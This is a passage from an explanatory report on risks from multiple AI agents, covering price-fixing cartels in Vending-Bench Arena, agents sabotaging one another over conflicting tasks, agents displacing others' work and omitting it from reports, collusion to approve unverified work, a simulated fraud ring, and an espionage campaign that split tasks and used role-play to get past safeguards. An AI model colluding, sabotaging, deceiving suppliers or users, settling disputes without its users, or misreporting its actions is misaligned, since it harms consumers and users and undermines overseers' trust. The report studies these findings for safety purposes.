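| **Explicit agreement** | Prices fall, unless tacit collusion takes over | Others protest or retaliate | Sellers can agree but not check |
| **Tacit collusion** | No change | Others retaliate, then prices recover | Prices fall |
| **Identical choices** | No change | No reaction | No change |

These are predictions for pure cases, and real agents may mix them. In Fish and colleagues' data, when one agent set a low price, its competitor tended to set low prices for several rounds, with the effect fading over time. High prices also persisted when the two firms used different pricing agents. Both findings suggest tacit collusion, though a pattern in ordinary play is weaker evidence than a response to a forced price cut, since something else may have led both agents to lower their prices. Identical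 agents don't necessarily collude. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which left them all worse off.

Replacing one of the sellers tests whether collusion belongs to the pair or to its members. Q-learning agents stop colluding when they meet a new rival. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that language models behaved differently, although in a task unrelated to prices. Two agents had to verify each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, and received a reward that favoured approval, so they learned to approve work without verifying it. They often continued after being told that the reward had stopped. When a new agent replaced one of the pair and there was no reward, the new agent never approved unverified work, but the old agent still sometimes did. If the reward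 remained, the old agent and its new partner also came to collude, even when the new partner ran on a different model.

Erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, and so did repairing the fault that had made honest verification impossible. If the same is true of pricing, an operator that discovers a cartel should clear the agents' memory as well as change their instructions.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

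Agents in the pricing games can do little except set a price. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, is a richer simulation. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and dealing with complaints. Vending-Bench Arena puts several such agents at one location, where they can email and trade with one another but are scored separately. According to TechFeed, the agents in the July 2026 games knew that their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because the models had human pseudonyms.

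Many of the agents formed cartels without being instructed to. In February 2026, Futurism reported a cartel formed by Claude Opus 4.6. Later results differ greatly between models, including models from the same company.

| Model | Andon Labs' report | Price-fixing in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May and June 2026 | Joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Started every cartel in five games |
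| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | Never accepted an invitation |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part |
| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | None in four games |

The agreements between AI sellers were explicit, and some raised prices considerably. After Opus 4.8 accepted one, it charged about 34% more for its main drinks. It also threatened a price war against a seller that didn't keep to the agreed prices. In theory, this kind of punishment makes collusion stable.

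Other agreements collapsed immediately. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which all the sellers paid $1.50 for a drink. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14, which reduced its margin from 65 to 64 cents a bottle. Andon Labs notes that customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so with three sellers this cut could nearly triple a seller's sales. Because an agent may propose a price floor only to undercut it, the number of cartels overstates the amount of stable collusion. But some cartels did hold for a while, even though the theory predicts that none should last when everyone knows the final day, as these agents did.

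Because five games are too few to say much about a model, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results from other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. The extra emails don't fully explain the gap, because Fable 5 also tried to coordinate in more than twice as large a share of its emails.

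### The training behind the cartels

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic traces some of the earlier misconduct to how it trained the previous model, Opus 4.7. Training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which behaved better in Vending-Bench but earned less because it fell for scams and negotiated badly. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had.

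The system card mentions dishonesty but not cartels, and it discusses the single-agent version of the game, which has no competitors to collude with. The Cooperative AI Foundation links the cartels to the same training and says that the bad behaviours disappeared once Anthropic removed that training. This is wrong for price-fixing, which Andon Labs still observed in Opus 4.8, though less often. The training probably encouraged cartels but was not their only cause. Even that is uncertain, because Anthropic probably changed other things between the two models.

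Cartels became common again with Fable 5 and Opus 5, then disappeared with Opus 5.5, within about four months. A measurement of how readily a model colludes can therefore be out of date by the next release. Refusing to collude also doesn't show that a model is honest in general. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

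### Does an instruction to maximise profit ask for collusion?

Andon Labs tells its agents that their primary goal is to maximise profits, and that it will judge them solely on their bank balance at the end of the year. A critic could argue that forming a cartel is a good way to follow this instruction, so the results reflect the prompt more than the model. This objection is partly right, because Fish and colleagues showed that a few words in a prompt can change prices substantially. Results from the arena therefore shouldn't be applied to agents with different instructions.

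But the instruction does not explain why the models behaved differently. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel in the same games where Fable 5 proposed them. Collusion was also not necessary for success. Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in those games, while GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games without any cartel and earned more on average than Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7. If the agents had colluded only because it made the most money, we would expect the best earners to have colluded most.

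Firms also give human managers profit targets without permitting them to break the law. Fable 5 evidently recognized this limit, since it described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". A firm that gives such an agent an ordinary profit target could be investigated for a cartel it never wanted. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance." An experimenter could test the objection by adding one sentence telling the agents to obey competition law. If cartels disappeared, the remedy would be simple. If they became tacit instead, the added sentence would mainly make them harder to detect.

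A more serious doubt is whether the agents believed that anyone could be hurt. Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed messages about prices, and Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Agents like these might behave better in a real shop. The doubt applies to good results too, because a model that recognises a test may refuse to collude for that reason. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-agent game in November 2026 and recalled details from the paper about it, such as that every product had a reference price, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude on ethical grounds, whereas Opus 4.8 seems to have refused mostly to avoid a penalty, so its refusals give less reassurance about markets where nobody is checking.

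Real markets provide some less direct evidence that avoids this problem. Several airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and colleagues, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This could reflect collusion, better knowledge of what each customer will pay, or the kind of firm that adopts such tools. The German petrol stations remain the clearest case, but they used older software. Even a 1% price rise across $10 trillion of yearly sales would cost buyers $100 billion, the Delphi survey's threshold for a catastrophic loss, though most of that money would go to sellers rather than be destroyed.

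## Agents with conflicting instructions or divided information

Rival sellers can all profit from agreeing on a high price. Other agents receive conflicting instructions, such as two agents told to book the same room for the same hour. Agents may also share a goal while each has only part of the information needed to reach it. In experiments with conflicting instructions or divided information, current models often coordinate badly, with results ranging from missed appointments to sabotage.

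### Three agents and one program

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, so at most one could succeed. The agents worked from separate virtual machines, could all change the machine that held the program, and did not know about one another at first. There were 120 four-hour episodes per model.

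With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They locked others out of their accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised harmful code as another agent's. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. The conflict arose because they were given three instructions that were ordinary individually but incompatible with one another.

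An episode counted as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

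The truce rate measures only how episodes end. Agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Such an episode counts as a truce, although at a real company it might have left a system broken for an hour. More capable models could also take forceful action sooner, so a high truce rate doesn't mean that an agent is harmless in a dispute.

### A truce can leave the users out

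In some truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained their conflicting orders to each other and asked a human to decide. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they settled the matter themselves by agreeing to compare how well the program ran in each language and keep the version that did best. The agent working in Rust expected Rust to win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour it. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then handed over the program and dropped what their users had asked for.

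The agents had no authority to make this decision, although a contest is a sensible way to settle a technical dispute and does less damage than sabotage. One user might have needed TypeScript because the rest of the company's software was written in it, which a speed test would not show. The truce may therefore count as collusion, even though it ended the conflict.

Private agreements would be more dangerous if one agent's instructions were a safeguard. Suppose one agent has to release a product by Friday and another has to block any release that fails a security test. If the second agent agrees to accept half the test, the agents no longer conflict, but the safeguard is gone. Someone who counted only conflicts would see an improvement. An agent that lets its peers release it from its instructions would illustrate the Cooperative AI Foundation's point that safe members do not guarantee a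 safe group. Some agents in the July attack did something similar when they treated another agent's "GO" as permission.

Agents that reach a truce behave well if they refer the question to their users, so that a human with authority hears about the agreement before it takes effect. If they decide the question themselves, they are at best making a lucky guess about what the users want. The 98% figure includes both kinds of truce, so we can't tell from it how often Mythos 5 handled the conflict well.

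### Pushing another task aside

Anthropic based its test of three agents with contradictory orders on behaviour it had seen in real use, though the setup may still seem contrived. More ordinary conflicts produce similar results. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 268 tasks that needed a resource another task was already using, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. They first checked that the agent's task would succeed if the resource were free, and that the existing task actually blocked it.

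Across 17 models, agents completed their own task but broke the existing one in 44.5% of runs. The rate was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 (25.2%) and highest for Qwen3.8-Max (61.2%), both running in the coding tool Claude Code. In one run, an agent cancelled another team's recurring meeting to get a room for a client meeting, then told its user only that the booking had succeeded.

Most of this was deliberate. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. A one-sentence request not to affect existing work reduced the share of runs in which they broke the other task by only about six percentage points, to 38.2%. In 31.9% of runs where an agent deliberately displaced another task and finished its own, its final report mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference, so a user reading it would have no reason to look for damage.

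These agents had permission to shut down other tasks, a permission that a careful operator might withhold. The existing task was an ordinary program that could not negotiate or retaliate. *ClashBench* therefore measures how readily agents displace an existing task, rather than how well they resolve disputes. Xie and colleagues describe it as a stress test that doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

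### One agent per user or one agent for all

Separate agents can also do badly when their users' requests leave room for compromise. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured this effect in 77 scenarios with simulated users. They compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. Seventy-four of the scenarios make up the benchmark MAMUBench.

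The table shows results for teams that could exchange messages, first for Opus 5 and then for Sonnet 5. The first two rows give the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best achievable. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | What the users share | One agent for all | One agent per user |
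|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight token budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | Machines that test code | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
| Personal assistants | A group order or booking | About twice the team's success rate | About half the coordinator's success rate |

The losses had different causes. In research computing, many agents in large teams did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams achieved only 7% of the best result and the Sonnet 5 teams 2%. Agents on GPT and Qwen models were less passive, but they stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, which Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher scores, so a good group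 score can hide behaviour that individual users would object to.

In the clinic, some models' success depended on how the information arrived. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded 92.8% of the time, almost as often as the coordinator (96.8%). When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams dropped to 56.9% and the coordinator only to 92.6%. Opus 5 teams had a different problem, often failing to act on facts they already had. In 80% of the cases they missed when facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but no agent had booked the patient. Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because the agents could still read shared patient notes and spent less time talking.

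The personal assistants' main problem was timing. In one scenario, four colleagues shared a $92 dinner budget, and one with coeliac disease wanted two cheap side dishes so that the others could eat well. His request was useless if it reached the agent placing the order too late. Across all the scenarios, the agent that made the final order or booking either already had the key request from its own user or was sent it by other agents in 94–99% of completed team episodes, but it had the request when it committed in only 47–67%.

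A coordinator may be the wrong standard. An agent that defends its own user's low-priority job is doing what that user wants, even if the group's total falls. People who share a calendar or a budget may also belong to different organisations and be unwilling to give one agent all their information. These concerns apply best to the computing budget, where one user's gain was often another's loss. They don't explain a request that arrives after the order, because a late request helps nobody.

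### Remedies that worked in one place and not another

In research computing, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, Claude teams beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were sixteen.

Adding a lead did not always help. In the hardest software-release scenario, adding one without further guidance reduced the Opus 5 team's result from 65% to 38%. When everyone knew the release manager's priorities and the lead told the owner of the lowest-ranked change to drop out, the average across the three release scenarios rose to 97% for both models, though with only about five episodes per scenario.

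In the clinic setting, the best set of instructions raised the success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. It told agents to give urgent patients a same-day appointment instead of an alternative, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator did not receive these instructions, or the release manager's priorities in the software test, and the same help might have improved its results too. The improved teams' lead over the coordinator in those settings therefore shows only that the losses can be repaired.

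For the personal assistants, allowing only a lead to place the final order made almost no difference. A software check that blocked the order while the agent had unread messages worked much better. When Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which the team had failed, Opus 5 teams met the request in 73.1% of reruns with the check and 45.5% with no changes. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%.

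The software check is probably the most useful of these remedies outside a laboratory. Agents that meet by chance on a booking site have no common operator to appoint a lead or write their instructions, but the site's owner can decide what they must read before they pay.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Psychologists have long used the hidden-profile test to study why groups fail to pool what they know. In the test, the facts that all members share suggest the wrong answer, and the facts that would correct it are spread among them. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

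*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of an evacuation in which four agents must choose between West City, East Town and North Hill. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has a shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. But one agent also knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which can still be reached by its driveway.

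Anthropic ran tests of this kind, with 400 episodes per model, in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. If four agents voted at random, the right option would win a majority 31% of the time (5 in 16), so most groups on the other models did little better than chance and some did worse.

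Human groups also struggle to combine information divided among their members. On three of the tasks in Li and colleagues' study, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% and single agents with full information averaged 80.7%. Agents could use the missing facts once someone mentioned them, but they rarely asked what others might know. Larger groups did worse, while simple rules for the discussion helped substantially.

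They also found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups did. Anthropic's results show a large jump at the top of its model range, which suggests that developers can't extrapolate from older models and have to test each new one.

A hidden-profile test resembles a break-in that requires several agents to combine flaws they have found separately. But the test is harder in one way, because agents have to realise that an unremarkable fact is decisive, whereas the value of a stolen password is obvious. Agents are therefore probably better at pooling obviously valuable information than these scores suggest, as the July message board showed.

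### Knowing whom to believe

Pooling information can backfire if some of it is false. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 remained about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62%.

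An agent does badly on this test if it too readily believes a claim from a single source, and badly on the hidden-profile test if it dismisses such a claim. Training a model to be more trusting in general would improve its hidden-profile result but worsen its result on this test. Mythos 5 did well on both, which suggests better judgement about evidence rather than a different level of trust.

Better judgement protects a legitimate team from a compromised member, but it may also protect a criminal team from disruption. Defenders could in principle disrupt a rogue swarm by planting false messages on its forum, but this would work less well against agents that check reports against each other. Nobody has tested this with a real swarm.

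### Copies that make the same mistake

A group can also fail because its agents approach a problem too similarly. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Agents on different models might also have flooded the system, because when others send constant requests, any agent trying to get its jobs run has a reason to do the same. A comparison with a mixed group would show whether the flooding depends on the agents being copies.

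Forecasts provide clearer evidence, because researchers can compare the errors of agents that have never interacted. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how many independent forecasters a group of agents is worth. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula for N agents is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents are worth ten independent forecasters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but only one if their errors are identical (ρ = 1). For copies of the same model, the measured correlation was 0.679, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. For agents on different models it was 0.396, which makes ten worth about 2.2, so using several vendors helps only modestly. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand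 copies of the same model would still be worth fewer than 1.5.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make mistakes similar to one another's. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues had seven models trade in 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what remained. What remained was more similar between more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. But seven models are a small sample, even though they form 21 pairs.

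The same study simulated a whole market. With accurate information, AI traders kept the price closer to the true value than traders who bought and sold at random did. Ross and colleagues then told every agent, in the same false commentary, that the usual signal of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline.

This result shows that agents can make a market more accurate under normal conditions and less accurate when they all rely on one bad source. An operator who tested them only with good information would miss this danger. The result does not prove that similar reasoning caused the errors, because the commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, which a more varied group of agents might also have followed.

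### When only cooperation avoids disaster

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested choices in which two sides could harm both themselves and others. It used 1,535 scenarios based on simple two-player games, and each of 15 models played against a copy of itself. In one scenario, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example of two agents overfishing a lake.

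The models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of scenarios, but in prisoner's dilemmas both sides cooperated only 47% of the time. Individual models ranged from 98% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast). Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between cooperation and general capability, so these results seem to reflect the models' inclinations more than their reasoning ability. Those inclinations also depended on framing, as most models chose not to cooperate when the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs.

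In a game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. International standoffs can have this structure. Models reached the best joint outcome in 77% of these scenarios.

Cobben and colleagues then added text describing ways to help the two sides cooperate. A neutral mediator that recommended an action to each side raised the overall share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in the game of Chicken, messages between the players increased crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts increased them to 38%. An agent that expects the other to swerve does best by driving straight, and if both agents act on that expectation, they collide. Letting agents communicate therefore does not always make them safer, even when disaster is the worst outcome for both.

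These were single decisions about written scenarios, and the promises were part of the text rather than real messages. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly might learn to keep their promises or when they can break them.

### Does weak coordination lower the risk?

Weak coordination gives some protection against harms that require a group to combine what its members know. This protection is limited because an attacker may need to succeed only once, unlike a clinic that has to book every urgent patient. A group that pools its facts in 17% of attempts, the lowest rate in Anthropic's hidden-profile test, would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.83¹⁰). The real figure would be lower because copies of one model tend to repeat their mistakes, but an attacker could vary the instructions. The agents in the July attack broke in even though they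 overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause.

Other harms happen because agents coordinate badly. Agents can sabotage programs, flood queues and cancel meetings without any skill at teamwork. The damage in these experiments was limited and mostly reversible, which is a reason to rate it lower than a joint attack. The same behaviour could be much worse in a system that controls hospital equipment or electricity, but none of these experiments tested such a system.

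The protection offered by weak coordination is also unlikely to last. Mythos 5 was far better than earlier models at pooling facts and ending disputes, and some of its truces replaced open conflict with private agreements that left the users out. Shen and colleagues likewise found that organisations of agents can be both more effective and less aligned than single agents. Weak coordination can therefore justify a lower estimate of how likely a joint attack is, but only for the models researchers have tested, and it is no reason to expect fewer accidents.

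## Fraud and espionage by groups of agents under human direction

Agents directed by a single criminal group or spy agency receive fewer conflicting orders. The harm they do depends on whether they comply with their orders and how much they gain from working together. Researchers have measured both in a simulation of online fraud. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows what a directed group can do to real targets, but nobody measured how much coordination contributed.

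### A fraud ring on a simulated social network

In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested 18 models for seven severe risks: collusion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

The laboratory analyses each risk in three parts. The deployment environment is the setting where agents act and what it allows them to do. The threat source is whatever leads them to cause harm, such as a malicious user or a loss of human control. The enabling capability is the skill they need to cause that harm.

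The environment for the collusion test was a simulated social network with public posts, private messages and payments. The laboratory describes the threat source as systemic, meaning it arises from many agents interacting with each other and with society, but in the test the source was an instruction to defraud people. The capabilities included planning, judging how suspicious a victim was, and dividing up roles. The laboratory used each model's average score on general benchmarks rather than measuring these capabilities separately.

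Ten fraudster agents ran on the model being tested, and 100 ordinary-user agents ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The fraudsters started with 140 posts covering 28 types of fraud, such as fake investments and fake charities. They could draw users into private chats, ask them for money, and message one another to plan. They shared a goal, but each could decide whether to cooperate.

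The laboratory measured harm in two ways. The population rate is the share of all users who lost money. The conversation rate is the share of private chats between a fraudster and a user that ended in a payment. If 10 of 40 chats end in a payment, each from a different user, and there are 100 users in all, the conversation rate is 25% and the population rate is 10%.

| Model running the fraudsters | Population rate | Conversation rate |
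|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 did by far the most damage, although both Claude models were more persuasive in private. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, a fuller study of the same simulation, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to its agents' public activity. They wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's agents, and new activity pushed fraudulent posts back into users' feeds. General ability was not enough for success, since OpenAI's o4-mini matched or beat DeepSeek-R1 on eight of the laboratory's eleven general benchmarks but defrauded only 6% of users.

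With one exception, the models almost never refused to take part. Llama 3.1 405B often took no action, but the highest refusal rate among the others was 0.3%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

### What cooperation added to the fraud

The laboratory also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the fraudsters unable to share information or plan together. The population rate fell from 41% to 17%, and the conversation rate from 60.2% to 35%. In the cooperating group, a lead agent told accomplices to pose as relatives or officials who could vouch for its story or create urgency.

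A gap of 24 users in 100 is probably too large to be due to chance. Results for what appears to be the same set-up vary by less than that. Ren and colleagues give population rates from 11% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3, and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4, which had 11% in the July report. This variation makes the order of the models in the middle of the table unreliable, but it is too small to undermine the main comparison.

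The gain may not have required several agents. One agent with ten accounts could also play both the fraudster and the helpful relative, but the laboratory did not test that. Agents that plan together also read and write more, so the two groups probably used different numbers of tokens. The result shows that a private channel made ten fraudsters more dangerous, but not that ten agents are better at fraud than one agent with the same total budget.

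A larger group did not claim more victims per agent. With DeepSeek-V3, ten fraudsters among 100 users had claimed 18 victims by the end of a long run, or 1.8 each. A hundred fraudsters among 1,000 users had claimed 165, or 1.65 each. The larger group started slowly but was catching up, so its number of victims per agent might have overtaken the smaller group's in a longer simulation.

### Why collusion received no threshold

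The laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can deploy green models with routine monitoring. They should add safeguards to yellow models and control their deployment, and should suspend development or deployment of red models. All models were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models were yellow for self-replication or deception, and most models were yellow for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

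The laboratory set no thresholds for collusion and assigned no model to a zone for it. The report's headline finding that every model is green or yellow therefore does not cover collusion, even for DeepSeek-R1. The laboratory argues that the risk depends on people and society as well as on the model, so a threshold based on the model's capabilities would miss part of it.

Ren and colleagues' results support the premise. When DeepSeek-V3 ran the fraudsters, they defrauded 11% of users running on Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% of users on a larger Qwen model, and 1% of users on DeepSeek-V3 itself. Defences mattered just as much. An AI monitor that banned suspicious accounts reduced the population fraud rate from 15% to 3%. When users warned one another, the rate fell to 2%, and the effect was nearly as large when only half took part. Coordination among potential victims can therefore cancel much of the fraudsters'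 advantage.

But the same reasoning would rule out thresholds for cyberattacks, whose success depends on the target's defences. The laboratory proposed a yellow line for self-replication based on a score in one simulated environment, and it could have done the same for collusion by specifying the victims and the defences. Collusion's dependence on society is a better reason to specify the environment a threshold applies to than to set no threshold.

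In the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested newer models for five of the seven risks but left out collusion. The 2025 figures are therefore still the laboratory's latest results for collusion, although developers have since replaced the models tested.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, designated GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

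People chose the targets and built the software that ran the attacks. Within that software, Claude acted as an orchestrator, giving separate technical tasks to subagents that also ran on Claude. The agents surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. People approved the main escalations, such as the first break-in and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

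Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. This figure measures labour, so it understates how much the campaign depended on people. An operator might spend only ten minutes approving a break-in, but the break-in would not go ahead without that approval. The estimate also excludes strategic decisions, such as whom to attack.

Splitting the work into pieces hid its purpose, because each piece looked legitimate by itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the campaign as a clear example of safeguards that work on single agents but fail on a group. That is probably right, but the operators also deceived Claude by claiming to be security professionals doing defensive work, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Because the operators used both deceptions, we can't tell from this case whether splitting the work would have been enough.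 The campaign was finally exposed by its sustained activity, which is easier to see across many sessions than in any single task.

In the espionage campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic's later test with lying scouts suggests that this obstacle may shrink as models improve.

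### Doubts about the account

Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let outsiders look for the same attackers. Some security researchers criticised these omissions when the report came out, and questioned whether the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic described. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the report advises security teams to use AI for defence.

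These are good reasons to treat the details with caution, particularly the 80–90% figure, which outsiders cannot recalculate. They are weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened, because Anthropic admitted that attackers had misused its product and got past its safeguards, and it reported the low success rate and the invented findings along with the more dramatic claims.

In a later Anthropic analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores to 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 known attack techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many, and Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to how it orchestrated its agents.

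The comparison does not isolate the effect of orchestration, because the score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. A state-sponsored group that breaks into government agencies would rank high even with a single agent. The number of techniques was also a poor predictor of the score across all 832 accounts (a correlation of 0.27), so it is not surprising that the top attacker used an ordinary number. Measuring the effect of orchestration would require comparing similar attackers with and without it.

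### The method spreads in 2026

Later cases make it less likely that GTG-1002 was a one-off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic writes that the group ran "agent swarms", but these were orchestrated teams rather than groups of peers, because a lead agent divided the work among subagents.

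Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters also used AI agents to do nearly all of the work in one operation. They stole more than 2,100 sets of login credentials, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. This supports the argument that groups of agents can act before defenders respond, though Anthropic does not report how long one agent would have taken.

Some outside evidence supports these newer cases. Microsoft had already published its own account, in July 2026, of a method that one of the groups used to steal data through hotel wifi. But the cases cannot be used to estimate how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and cannot see attackers who use other companies' models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, so the cases also provide little evidence of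 what those models would add.

### AI personas in politics

Coordinated agents could also try to change what people believe. Schroeder and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) that groups of AI personas could enter online communities and create a false impression of public agreement. Each persona would keep a lasting identity and memory, adapt to people's responses, and vary its wording so that the personas did not look like copies of one account. Accomplices in the fraud simulation similarly vouched for one another's stories. People tend to trust a claim more when several apparently independent sources repeat it.

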